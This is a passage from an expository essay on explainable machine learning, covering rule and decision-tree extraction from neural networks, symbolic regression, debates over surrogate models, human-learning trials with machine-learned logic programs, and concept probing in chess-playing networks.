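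A unit deep inside a network usually has no name, so a rule about it may mean nothing to a reader. Towell and Shavlik avoided this problem by building each network from textbook rules before training it. They then assumed that each unit kept roughly its original meaning. They say their inspection of trained networks mostly supported this assumption.

One of Towell and Shavlik's tasks was to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. They began with 14 rules from the biological literature, so strict that they rejected all 53 real promoters in the data. Training corrected the network but left it with about 3,000 links. An older method, which searches for every combination of inputs that switches a unit on, turned the network into 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. The m-of-n method produced fewer rules than the original 14, with about as many conditions, and they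 were not significantly less accurate than the network. These counts leave out a final step that can split one rule into several. Even so, Towell and Shavlik called the result "somewhat murky".

### Querying the network instead

Other methods ignore the weights and use only the model's answers. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 132 ways of extracting symbols from trained models and found that nearly half work like this. In principle, these methods work on any model that sorts cases or predicts numbers, even if its weights are secret. A method that reads the weights works on only one kind of model, but it has more information to use.

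Using a network's internal activity can make the conversion faster. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that turns a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than any known method that relies on queries alone. The guarantee assumes that the network's internal activity already represents each path of the tree in a simple form, which may not be true of a real network.

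The best-known query method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1996) described in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It grows a decision tree as follows:

1. Run the network on its own training examples and replace their labels with the network's answers. The tree begins as a single endpoint that contains all of them.
2. Choose the endpoint where another question could help most. The score is the share of cases that reach the endpoint, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. An endpoint with 40% of the cases and 10% disagreement scores 0.04, so it has to wait behind one with 10% of the cases and 60% disagreement, which scores 0.06.
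3. Collect at least 1,000 cases that would reach this endpoint. If there are too few real ones, invent more that fit the answers given so far along the path, and get the network's answer for each.
4. Find the single question that best separates the network's answers. Then try to improve it by adding conditions one at a time, which may turn "A" into "at least one of A and B" or "both A and B", and later into a longer m-of-n question.
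5. Leave an endpoint alone once further queries make it 95% certain that at least 95% of the cases there get the same answer. Stop altogether when no endpoint needs another question or the tree has 15 questions.

Each question in a decision tree splits the data, so the lower questions in an ordinary tree may depend on a handful of examples. TREPAN avoids this problem because it can always invent more. But it draws each feature separately from the values in the training data, so it can produce combinations that never occur, and the tree may then use some of its 15 questions on them.

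A later relative of TREPAN comes with a guarantee. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) uses "probably approximately correct" learning, a theory of how many examples a learner needs, to choose the number of queries. For a tree that matches the model on every sampled case, a standard version of the bound is

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where m is the number of queries, N the number of trees the method could have produced, ε the allowed rate of disagreement and δ the allowed risk that the guarantee fails. With 20 possible yes-or-no questions and room for 15 of them in the tree, N is at most about 2 × 10³¹. If ε and δ are both 0.05, about 1,500 queries are enough. The guarantee covers new cases drawn in the same way as the queries, and it gives only an overall rate. It can't identify the cases where the tree is wrong. The paper applies the method to gender bias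 in language models based on BERT, a model from 2018, and each tree covers one narrow yes-or-no decision rather than everything the model knows.

### Fidelity, accuracy and size together

A fidelity score means little without the tree's size and the accuracy of both the tree and the network. Craven and Shavlik measured all of these on four tasks, using networks with one layer of at most 40 intermediate units. For comparison, they trained ordinary trees directly on the data with C4.5, a standard program.

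| Task | Network's accuracy | Ordinary tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity | Questions in ordinary tree | Questions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

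The TREPAN trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than the ordinary trees, though for promoters the advantage over ordinary trees could be due to chance. They also had fewer questions than the ordinary trees, but the questions were longer. Counting each condition separately, the TREPAN tree for promoters had 23.8 conditions, compared with 11.2 in the ordinary tree, while the TREPAN tree for protein-coding DNA had 36, compared with 155.

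On promoters, the tree agreed with the correct answers more often than it agreed with the network. The two disagreed on 14.3% of sequences, and since there are only two possible answers, one of them was right each time. The network was 3 points more accurate overall, so it must have been right and the tree wrong on about 8.7% of all sequences, and the tree right and the network wrong on about 5.7%. The network made errors on 9.4% of sequences, so the tree reproduced only about two-fifths of the network's mistakes. For the votes in Congress, where the task is to identify a member's party, the tree reproduced about four-fifths of them by the same calculation.

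Towell and Shavlik measured this in a second DNA task. Their m-of-n rules agreed with the network on 93% of the training examples overall, including 95% of those the network got right but only 31% of those it got wrong. Simplifying a network probably removes the small, odd influences that cause many of its errors. That suits someone who only wants correct answers, but an engineer who reads the rules to find out where the network fails will miss most of the failures, even though overall fidelity is high.

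Researchers can usually raise fidelity by allowing a larger tree. Craven and Shavlik set the limit of 15 questions to keep their trees readable, and they accepted that some networks would need very large trees. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) discusses the same problem for models that combine the votes of many trees. Methods that rebuild such a model as a single tree can in principle produce one that grows exponentially, so the paper fixes the depth in advance and looks for the most faithful tree within that limit. Each extra level can double the number of endpoints, so the maximum number of questions rises from 15 at depth 4 to 1,023 at depth 10.

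A network can also be trained so that it is easier to translate into a decision tree. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) adds a penalty during training that favours simpler weights. Trees extracted from these networks had a fidelity of at least 0.90 in all but one case. The penalty both raised fidelity and shortened the average path through the tree in most cases.

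M-of-n questions keep trees small, but according to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), they make TREPAN harder to apply to problems with many inputs, and several later methods turn them back into ordinary questions. A picture, for example, has thousands of inputs. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) extracts m-of-n rules from image networks one layer at a time, but to understand a rule about a unit in a middle layer, the reader must still work out what the unit detects.

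### Trees with pictures for questions

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a small calculation. Each branching point has a filter, which is a weight for every pixel, and the probability of going right is

p = σ(β(x · w + b))

Here x is the image, w the filter, b a constant and β a number that controls how decisive the choice is. The function σ converts any total to a value between 0 and 1. Each endpoint has fixed probabilities for the possible answers, and the tree uses the endpoint that the image is most likely to reach. Because every step is gradual, the tree can learn from a network's softened outputs by distillation.

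On handwritten digits, the network was right 99.21% of the time. A soft tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% when it learned from the labels alone and 96.76% when it also learned from the network, so distillation closed about half of the gap. In predicting the final results of Connect Four games, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60%. On a set of measurements of printed letters, it raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, but the group of networks the tree learned from scored 95.9%.

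Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, which is how often the tree agreed with its teacher, but the two models' accuracies put an upper limit on it. On the letters, the teacher was right at least 14.9 percentage points more often than the tree, so the two agreed on at most 85.1% of cases. On the digits, the limit is 97.55%.

Frosst and Hinton argue that these trees are easy to explain because anyone can look at the filters along the path to an answer. One filter separates 3s from 8s by checking the two places where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8, which makes sense as a picture. But a path through the digit tree has eight filters of 784 weights each, and the whole tree has 255 filters. In Connect Four, they inspected the first filter and concluded that games played at the edges of the board differ from games in the centre. They did not check whether other people would share their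 interpretation of the weights or play better for knowing it. Wagner (2022), in *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned*, applied soft trees to pictures of clothes and small colour photographs, then turned to a different method, based on logic and named concepts, to overcome the limitations he found.

### Searching for a formula

Rules and trees suit yes-or-no decisions. If a network predicts a quantity, such as a force, a formula may be shorter than a set of rules or a tree. Symbolic regression searches for such a formula. It combines variables, constants and operations such as addition and division into many candidate formulas, scores each on its errors and length, and varies the best ones to make new candidates.

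Suppose part of a network takes the distance r between two objects and returns 12 when r is 1, 3 when r is 2 and 0.75 when r is 4. The candidate formula 12/r gives 12, 6 and 3, which fits only the first value, while 12/r² fits all three. A formula with more terms could fit them too, but 12/r² would rank higher because it is shorter.

Symbolic regression soon becomes impractical with many variables, because the number of possible formulas grows rapidly. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) searched for formulas for the parts of a network separately. They used graph networks, which calculate a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of interacting objects and combine the messages to predict what each object will do. They trained the networks to use as few numbers in their messages as possible. They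 then ran symbolic regression on each part and recovered known physical laws, including laws of force.

The method was also applied to a problem where nobody knew the answer. From a detailed simulation of dark matter, it produced a new formula that predicts how concentrated the dark matter is from the masses of nearby structures. The formulas also did better than the network on data unlike the training data. A perfectly faithful copy of the network would have done worse on such data, because it would have reproduced behaviour that was partly an accident of training and that a short formula was too simple to capture.

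The success depended on choices people made beforehand. Cranmer and colleagues gave the network a structure that matches physics, in which objects affect each other in pairs, and the laws they recovered were already short. Nothing suggests that a network that recognises faces contains a short formula.

### Should anyone translate a network at all?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to explaining opaque models with simpler substitutes for important decisions, such as those made in courts and hospitals. If a substitute matched the original perfectly, she argued, nobody would need the original. If it matches on 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and the person who receives it usually can't tell which group their case is in. Even when the two models agree, the explanation may be wrong, because the substitute may rely on different features from the original.

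Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Journalists at ProPublica had fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin replied that their model assumed too simple a relationship with age, so its use of race did not show that COMPAS used race. She proposed training a readable model from the start instead. On data from Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. She held that for tables of meaningful features, it is often wrong to assume that a readable model must be less accurate.

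The figures for TREPAN and the m-of-n rules support her warning about substitutes, since both fell short where the network was wrong, and that is where a person harmed by a bad decision most needs an accurate explanation. But the first step of her argument is a weaker objection than it sounds. Extraction succeeds if it produces a small tree with perfect fidelity, because people can then use the tree and discard the network.

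Ciatto and colleagues' survey takes the opposite view on accuracy. It cites experts' observation that more accurate kinds of model tend to be harder to interpret, but concedes that the usual picture of this trade-off is informal because nobody has a measure of interpretability. The heart disease results fit this pattern, with 84.5% accuracy for the network and 71.0% for the ordinary tree, but they come from 303 patients and one tree-learning program of the early 1990s. Rudin could fairly ask how today's best readable model would do. Her case is weaker for images and sound, where the inputs are not meaningful features. She has worked on image networks that justify an answer by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, but these still contain an ordinary network that nobody can read.

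The objection about substitutes does not apply to Frosst and Hinton's proposal, because they use the network only to train the tree, which then makes the decisions. The tree's explanations are therefore true of the model that decides, even where the tree differs from the network. Training by distillation also makes the tree more accurate than one trained without the network. The proposal is compatible with Rudin's advice, because the result is a readable model.

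A customer or an inspector who has to deal with somebody else's model can't replace it with a readable one but may be able to query it, so a substitute built from its answers may be their only option. By Páez's standard, an extracted tree may be true enough for an inspector to use as a lead, but not for explaining to an applicant why she was refused, unless someone has checked it against the model for her case.

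### Counting symbols instead of asking readers

Both sides in this dispute assume that people can understand a small tree or a short list of rules, but the researchers who developed the methods rarely tested this. Craven and Shavlik wrote that comprehensibility is hard to measure. They counted questions and conditions instead, and argued from those counts that their trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones. Towell and Shavlik also counted, and then judged the rules themselves. The survey of 132 methods classifies them by what they take in, what they produce, how they work and whether software is available (it is for 27), but not by whether anyone tested the output on readers. It defines extraction as producing knowledge that is intelligible to people and highly faithful to the model, but sets no minimum for either.

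Length is a poor guide to what people can understand, as the loan rule about 60 of 100 questions showed. The form of an explanation also matters. Confalonieri and colleagues argue that a tree is easier to follow for one case, while weights make it easier to see what would happen if one feature changed. They suggest measuring how accurately and quickly people can use each form. This is easier than a test of comprehensibility if readers keep the explanation in front of them.

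One reported test with users involved Trepan Reloaded, an extension of TREPAN that uses a formal description of the subject and gives priority to questions about its more general concepts. In an online study, people understood the resulting trees better than trees built without that description. The advantage came from the choice of concepts, as it did when Shapiro's chess master named the middle steps of an endgame. But the study compared one kind of tree with another, so it can't show whether people learn more from an extracted tree than from the examples alone.

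## Trials in which people learned from machine-made logic programs

Four papers since 2018 compare people who studied only examples with people who studied a logic program that a machine had learned. Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College London and Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg co-wrote all four, so independent researchers still need to check the results.

### How a program finds rules

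Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning in which both the data and the result are logical statements. The program starts with background facts and with positive and negative examples of the relation it has to learn. It searches for rules that, together with the facts, entail every positive example and no negative one. If B stands for the facts, H for the rules and ⊨ for "logically implies", the requirements are

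B ∪ H ⊨ e for every positive example e

B ∪ H ⊭ e for every negative example e

Suppose Ada is Ben's mother, Ben is Cleo's father, Dan is Eve's father and Eve is Finn's mother. The positive examples of "grandparent" are Ada with Cleo and Dan with Finn, and the negative examples are Ada with Ben and Cleo with Ada. Metagol, the program in the 2018 trial, builds rules from templates. One template is "X is P of Y if X is Q of someone who is R of Y". Metagol replaces Q and R with relations it has been given. With "mother" in both places, the rule covers neither positive example. "Mother" followed by "father" covers Ada and Cleo, and "father" followed by "mother" covers Dan and Finn. Together, these two rules cover both positive examples and neither negative one, but they miss a mother's mother and a father's father, because no example included either.

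If the examples include all four kinds of grandparent, the program needs four such rules. Inventing a predicate, which is a named relation that isn't in the facts or examples, reduces this to three. Two rules define the new relation, p1: X is p1 of Y if X is Y's mother, and X is p1 of Y if X is Y's father. The third rule is that X is a grandparent of Y if X is p1 of someone who is p1 of Y. For great-grandparents, the program needs three rules with p1 and eight without it. People would call this relation "parent", but its name in the program is p1, so readers have to work out what it means.

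### Names and invented predicates

In 2016 Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested whether an invented predicate helps readers understand a program, as Shapiro's intermediate ideas seemed to help with chess endgames. They analysed answers from 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had taken at least one course in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Each student read programs for four family relations (grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor). Every program called its relation "p", so students couldn't tell from the name which relation it defined. Some students saw the words "mother" and "father" in the rules, while others saw q1 and q2. Two of each student's programs used the invented predicate, p1, and two didn't. Students answered seven questions about each program.

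Students did better with the familiar words, but the invented predicate, p1, made no general difference. The only sign of a benefit was with great-grandparents, the relation whose program p1 shortened most, and only among students who saw q1 and q2 and had to name the relation after answering the questions. These students got about 1.6 more questions right with p1, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

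Students who could say what "p" meant answered significantly more questions correctly. Recognising a familiar idea may make a program easier to use, but the researchers point out that students who can already follow the program may also find it easier to name the relation. Their results give some support to the second explanation, because asking students to name the relation before they answered didn't improve their scores. Only 32 of the 78 recognised "ancestor", even though its program is short. Its rule refers to itself, since X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y or a parent of one of Y's ancestors.

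### The grandparent rule in disguise

In a second experiment, the researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in fictitious chemistry, in which students had to work out which pairs counted as "exothermic". The 43 students again had a good background in Prolog and logic. Metagol learned four rules from a small set of examples. The researchers gave 22 students the same examples and asked them to find the rules. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and only one was correct. The others' rules were often too narrow or too broad.

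These students took a seven-question test, then saw the machine's rules and took a second test of the same form. The group's average rose from 1.76 to 5.24, excluding the successful student, who got full marks both times. The other 21 students did an unrelated task, then saw the rules and averaged 4.33 on their only test.

Part of the rise from 1.76 to 5.24 may be due to practice. No control group took both tests without seeing the rules, so the size of this effect is unknown. Comparing the two groups on their first test is more reliable, because the researchers assigned students at random. This comparison should include the successful student, since the other group may have included someone equally able. That raises the average with examples alone to 2.0, and the students with the rules lead by 2.3 questions, more than three times the standard error. Once both groups had seen the rules,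 their averages differed by 0.9, which could reflect practice, the earlier effort to find the rules, or chance.

The score without the rules may also understate what those students knew. Guessing on the five yes-or-no questions would give 2.5 correct answers on average, more than the group's 1.76 for the whole test. Many students probably answered "don't know" instead of guessing, so the rules may have raised scores partly by making students more confident. But the score of 4.33 with the rules is well above what guessing would produce.

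*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning, the strictest of Michie's three standards. I think that is fair for readers who already know Prolog. They could read the machine's rules as written, which most doctors or bank customers could not. The researchers planned a further trial that would put the rules into ordinary language for people who don't know Prolog.

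### The Island Game

Later trials did put the rules into words. Ai and colleagues first tried to teach noughts and crosses with explanations based on their program's rules, including the pair rule. They found no consistent effect among Imperial College students, pupils at a German middle school or workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They thought the adults knew the game too well to improve much and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

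They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, which has three islands with three territories each. Each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The nine territories correspond to the nine cells of the original game. If the islands are the rows, five resources can stand for the three columns and two diagonals. Few players would notice that every position and winning move has an exact counterpart in noughts and crosses.

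Participants first chose moves in 15 positions, of which five could be won in one move, five in two and five in three. In training, they chose between two moves in each of nine positions and found out which was right. One group also got text and highlighted pictures that explained why the right move worked and the wrong one failed. For a win in two moves, the text applied the pair rule to the position on the screen. Finally, everyone played the first 15 positions again, rotated or mirrored.

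Of 90 Mechanical Turk workers, the main analysis covered 58 whose first scores were close to average, with 29 in each group. The researchers wanted to leave out people who already played well or who struggled with the website. The results depended on how far ahead the player had to look:

| Win in | Machine's rule | Effort compared with searching through moves | Result with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
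| One move | Complete a line | Same | No clear difference |
| Two moves | Get two pairs while the opponent has none | Lower | Better than learning alone (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Get one pair, let the opponent block it, then use the two-move rule | Lower | Worse than learning alone (p = 0.005) |

The two groups started at the same level on the three-move positions, but the scores of the group with explanations fell. This is the clearest case in these trials of a correct explanation doing harm. A player who remembered only that getting one pair is good would have a reason to choose bad moves, and Ai and colleagues also attribute the drop to partial learning.

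Few players could state the rule for a win in two moves, even after reading it. The researchers asked 30 of the workers to describe their strategies and counted a description as high quality if it covered every part of the rule clearly and in order. In the group with explanations, 2 of 37 descriptions met this standard, compared with 1 of 33 in the other group. Ai and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the difference is a single description. In a student sample, the figures were 9 of 23 and 1 of 9, from only 13 people. Nobody gave a high-quality description of a three-move win.

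### Two limits on a useful explanation

Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window", a measurable concept related to Michie's human window. They propose that a machine's rules will harm learners if there are too many possible programs of the same size for people to search through, and that the rules can help only if they take less effort to apply than a basic solution.

The first limit treats a learner as someone who searches through possible programs. If a program has n rules, built from m templates and p known relations with at most j conditions per rule, the number of possible programs is

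mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

For the Island Game, m is 4, while p and j are both 2, so each extra rule multiplies the number of possible programs by 4 × 2³ = 32. There are about 1,000 possible programs with two rules and about 1 million with four. The program for a three-move win has seven rules when written out in full, and there are about 34 billion (32⁷) possible programs of that length. The researchers limited programs to two rules for the Mechanical Turk workers and four for the students, because the participants' descriptions rarely covered more.

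The second limit is based on the number of symbols a person would have to keep in mind to apply the rules step by step. A board takes ten symbols, one for the board itself and nine for its cells. A request for a legal move takes 12 symbols, counting the word "move", the board and a blank for the result. The answer takes 21 because the new board replaces the blank, and one more symbol marks success, for a total of 34. Looking ahead through moves and replies adds many such steps, and counting pairs avoids some of them. For a win in one move, the machine's rule is only to look for a winning move, which players would do anyway, so it saves no effort.

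This fits all three rows of the table, but the researchers set the first limit using the same trial it was supposed to explain. Three-move wins also differ from two-move wins in more than the length of the rule, because the player has to predict a reply and plan beyond it. To test the limit properly, researchers could write programs of different lengths for the same skill, predict which ones will be too long, and then teach people with them. The more general point that an explanation must save more effort than it requires is plausible without the formula.

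### Merging before sorting

If long programs are hard to learn, it may help to teach them in parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* with merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones. To sort 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, it first sorts neighbouring pairs to get 4 6, 2 5 and 1 3. It merges the first two pairs into 2 4 5 6, then merges that list with 1 3. To merge two lists, it compares the first remaining item of each and takes the smaller, repeating this until one list runs out. It then adds the rest of the other list to the end.

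Participants saw pictures of fruit and could compare their weights only two at a time, on a balance. The researchers recruited 124 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed the results of 79 who had scored close to average on a reasoning test. Some learned merging before sorting, and others learned sorting first. Within each order, half also saw explanations of merging based on rules that a program had learned. Nobody got an explanation of sorting, because that would have introduced merging too early for those who learned sorting first. The researchers scored answers by how closely they matched the correct order, so 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 scored 0.657 out of 1.

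People who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting in the final test. The explanations made no significant difference to either merging or sorting scores. Ai and colleagues had predicted that the explanations wouldn't help with merging, because the machine's rules for merging were no easier to apply than the most basic solution. The result is consistent with the second limit of the cognitive window, but almost any small trial of a weak explanation would also find no significant difference.

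To explain the effect of order, Ai and colleagues compared the sorting program that the machine learned after it had learned merging with one it learned without merging. The first has three rules and uses eight relations, while the second has five rules and uses six. Their formula raises the number of relations to the power of the number of rules, which gives 8³ = 512 for the first program and 6⁵ = 7,776 for the second, so a learner who already knows merging has far fewer programs to consider.

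Timing could also explain the result. Everyone took the sorting test last. People who learned merging first went straight from sorting practice to the sorting test. The others had a merging lesson and a merging test in between, so they may have forgotten some of what they practised. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that people remember some positions in a sequence better than others, but argue that participants also changed how they sorted, which better memory alone wouldn't explain. A trial could separate the two causes by giving everyone the same delay before the final test.

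The researchers identified people's methods by comparing the order of their weighings with 24 versions of known sorting algorithms. Among the 20 people who learned merging first without explanations, the number who used merge sort at least once rose from 2 in practice to 9 in the test. Among the 20 who learned merging first with explanations, the number who used quicksort rose instead, from 7 to 13. Quicksort picks one item, separates the rest into lighter and heavier groups, and sorts each group. For the people given explanations in this comparison, answers that resembled quicksort averaged 0.83, compared with 0.73 for other methods.

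Ai and colleagues conclude that learning merging first, with explanations, led people to adopt an efficient strategy and perform better. Their results are weak evidence that the explanations taught anything. The explanations were about merging, yet merge sort became more common in the group that didn't get them. People also chose their own methods, so better sorters may have preferred quicksort. And the researchers examined several methods in each group and reported those with the most distinct changes, which makes a chance pattern more likely to appear.

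### Explanations written by language models

For the game and sorting trials, researchers wrote templates by hand to put the machine's rules into words. Each new topic needs new templates, so Ai and colleagues tried to automate the work in a paper first posted in September 2025. They wanted to teach people to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault.

In their main task, a circuit has one faulty gate, and the learner can supply power to a cable to see whether a light bulb comes on. The best first test divides the possible faults as evenly as possible. If a test leaves a fraction p of the possibilities on one side, its expected information in bits is

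H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four-four gives 1 bit of information. A two-six split gives 0.81 bits, and a one-seven split gives 0.54. The researchers scored each choice of test by how much information it gave, with full marks for the best test available in each circuit.

An inductive logic programming system called Hopper learned the strategy in five steps, each from a single circuit. It first learned to recognise when all the current from one gate passes through another. It then learned to divide the gates into two groups, count them, find the most even division and choose the matching test. Two language models trained on program code, Qwen2.5 Coder and StarCoder V2, translated the programs into plain English. DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet then turned the translations into an explanation for learners.

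The researchers recruited 150 people online and analysed the results of 144. During training, 40 learned from tasks with feedback alone, 62 also got the language models' explanations, and 42 got short explanations by experts instead. Everyone then chose tests for circuits, for water pipes with a blockage and for finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works in all three, so the pipes and lists tested whether people could transfer what they had learned.

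In the analysis they had planned in advance, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three tasks. The language models' explanations may still have helped, because with groups of 40 and 62, a direct comparison would miss a real benefit of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time. But there was no sign of the large advantage that students got from the machine's rules in the chemistry trial.

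The experts' explanations did seem to help people who did well on their first trial. Among these 56 people, those given expert explanations chose better circuit tests than either of the other groups, by about one standard deviation. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they had not planned it, and they also looked at smaller subgroups based on reading time and item difficulty. With only 56 people across three groups, a few unusual scores can change the result a lot. If "first trial" means the first item of the final test, the explanations could also have influenced who counted as doing well. The finding is a good reason to run another study, but it doesn't show that short explanations work.

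### High ratings for explanations that did not help

Before the trial, the researchers had used three language models, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, to score each explanation from 1 to 10. Explanations from the full process scored higher than those from a language model that hadn't seen the translated programs, and higher than the handwritten templates from the game and sorting trials. The Island Game templates had helped people find two-move wins, but the players had seen them with pictures, while the models scored only the text.

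The judges' prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. These factors favour long explanations, even though a learner has to remember the content. The experts' explanation of how to choose a test has 38 words and amounts to picking the test "for which the smaller group is largest". The language model's version has more than 300. It introduces a Test Point Evaluator, a Circuit Divider, a Group Size Calculator and an Optimal Test Finder, and gives five numbered steps for using them. Most of this is correct, but the learner has to remember four new names for one simple idea.

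Length was probably not the only problem, because the language model's explanation of how to divide the gates is wrong for some circuits. Suppose a battery feeds gates 1 and 2, both of these feed gate 3, and gate 3 feeds the bulb. A learner supplies power to the cable between gates 1 and 3, and the bulb comes on. Gates 2 and 3 must be working, so the fault is in gate 1. The experts' explanation gives this answer, because it puts a gate in the suspect group if all its current leads to the test point. The language model's explanation is based on which gates get their power only from the test point, and it treats a gate that also has other sources as possibly faulty, so gate 3 remains a suspect. The researchers had checked this explanation and chosen it as a correct account of the learned strategy, so people can miss such errors too.

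The researchers did catch other errors that the judges missed. One explanation relied on counting the gates before and after each test point along the path to the bulb, which fails when a circuit branches. The three judges still gave it 8, 6 and 9 out of 10. For the task of dividing the gates, the researchers rejected several high-scoring explanations for ignoring how the circuit was connected.

Ai and colleagues conclude that ratings by language models do not predict how much people learn. Their trial supports this only for one set of explanations and one scoring prompt. The models might do better if the prompt penalised length or asked them to predict which new circuits a reader would get wrong, but researchers would still have to compare those predictions with real learners' results.

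Models from early 2025 produced the explanations and ratings. Newer models may make fewer mistakes about circuits, but I know of no repeat of the trial with them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, from August 2026, argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central aim for AI systems that do research, and still cites the 2018 trial as its evidence that a machine can meet the standard. A repeat should test short and long explanations from the same model, after a careful check that both are correct, so that errors don't vary with length.

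## Teaching people concepts found inside a network

A tree or set of rules that covers everything a network does may be too long for anyone to learn. But a person may want only one idea from the network, like one of the intermediate ideas that made Shapiro's endgame rules much shorter. Researchers can look for such an idea in the network's internal activity, the list of numbers that each layer calculates from an input, without explaining the rest of the network.

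### Reading known ideas from the activity

A probe is a small formula that tries to read a known idea from one layer. Researchers collect many inputs, note whether the idea is present in each, and record the layer's activity. They then fit a weight to each number so that the total predicts whether the idea is present:

g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the activity, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The network does not change. If the probe also works on new inputs, the layer contains information about the idea. The list w is then a concept vector, a direction in the activity that represents the idea.

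In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They defined each concept as a function that gives every position a number. One function returned 1 if the player to move had both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for ideas such as king safety. They fitted each probe to between 50,000 and 100,000 positions from human games.

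AlphaZero learned without any human games, yet the probes could read many human concepts from its activity, at least in part. A probe might score well just because the concept is easy to work out from the board, so McGrath and colleagues also tried probes on the raw board and on the network before training. Those probes often scored poorly, so training had made the information easier to read. For many concepts, the scores stayed low for about the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly. Most of the rise was in the first 10 of the network's 20 layers.

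A network does not necessarily use a concept that a probe can detect in it. For example, McGrath and colleagues could use probes to read imbalance, a Stockfish measure, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer of its main body. Imbalance also added almost nothing when they used Stockfish's concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. They accept that probes show correlation, not causation.

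In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a chess-playing transformer, the type of network behind most language models, for six ideas. The network plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The ideas included control of the centre and knight outposts, where pawns support a knight deep in the opponent's position. In early layers, the probes were right up to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy for most ideas had fallen to between 50% and 65%.

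Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become more alien as it gets closer to choosing a move. A simpler explanation is that the last layers have to produce a move and do not have to keep a fact about the centre in readable form once earlier layers have used it. A low score may also reflect a poorly trained probe rather than a missing concept. One kind of probe had access to the activity for the whole board, so it could in principle have copied a simpler kind that used only the activity for the proposed move, but it scored 12 to 17 percentage points lower on standard chess.

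The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that memorised openings don't help. In their summary they report a 10–20% drop in accuracy, but in their detailed results the drops range from about 1 to 12 percentage points. They attribute the drop to the network's reliance on memorised patterns, but some of it may come from the probes, which were trained on standard positions.

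Neither study tested human learners, and players would gain little from being taught ideas they already have. McGrath and colleagues also split AlphaZero's activity into patterns without human labels, but they could not explain most of those in its later layers.

### Finding an idea that nobody has named

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess ideas that the program has and people lack. They could not label positions with an idea they didn't know, so they used AlphaZero's own choices instead. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations and picks the one it rates best. Schut and colleagues compared the line it picked with a worse line from the same tree, and looked for a direction in the activity that separated them:

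minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|, such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t

The activity after t moves is z_t⁺ in the chosen line and z_t⁻ in the rejected one, and v is the concept vector. Minimising the total size of the entries of v pushes most of them to zero, so the vector contains little that is unnecessary. The optimisation problem is convex, so a computer can't get stuck on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

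Suppose a layer has only three numbers and each line is two moves long:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | 3, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, −1 |
| After two moves | 4, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 4 | 2, 1, −3 |

A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as printed, so this example requires the chosen line to score at least 1 higher after each move. The smallest vector that meets this requirement is (0.5, 0, 0). It gives no weight to the second and third numbers, so the concept is whatever the first number tracks. Schut and colleagues searched two layers with 16,384 numbers each.

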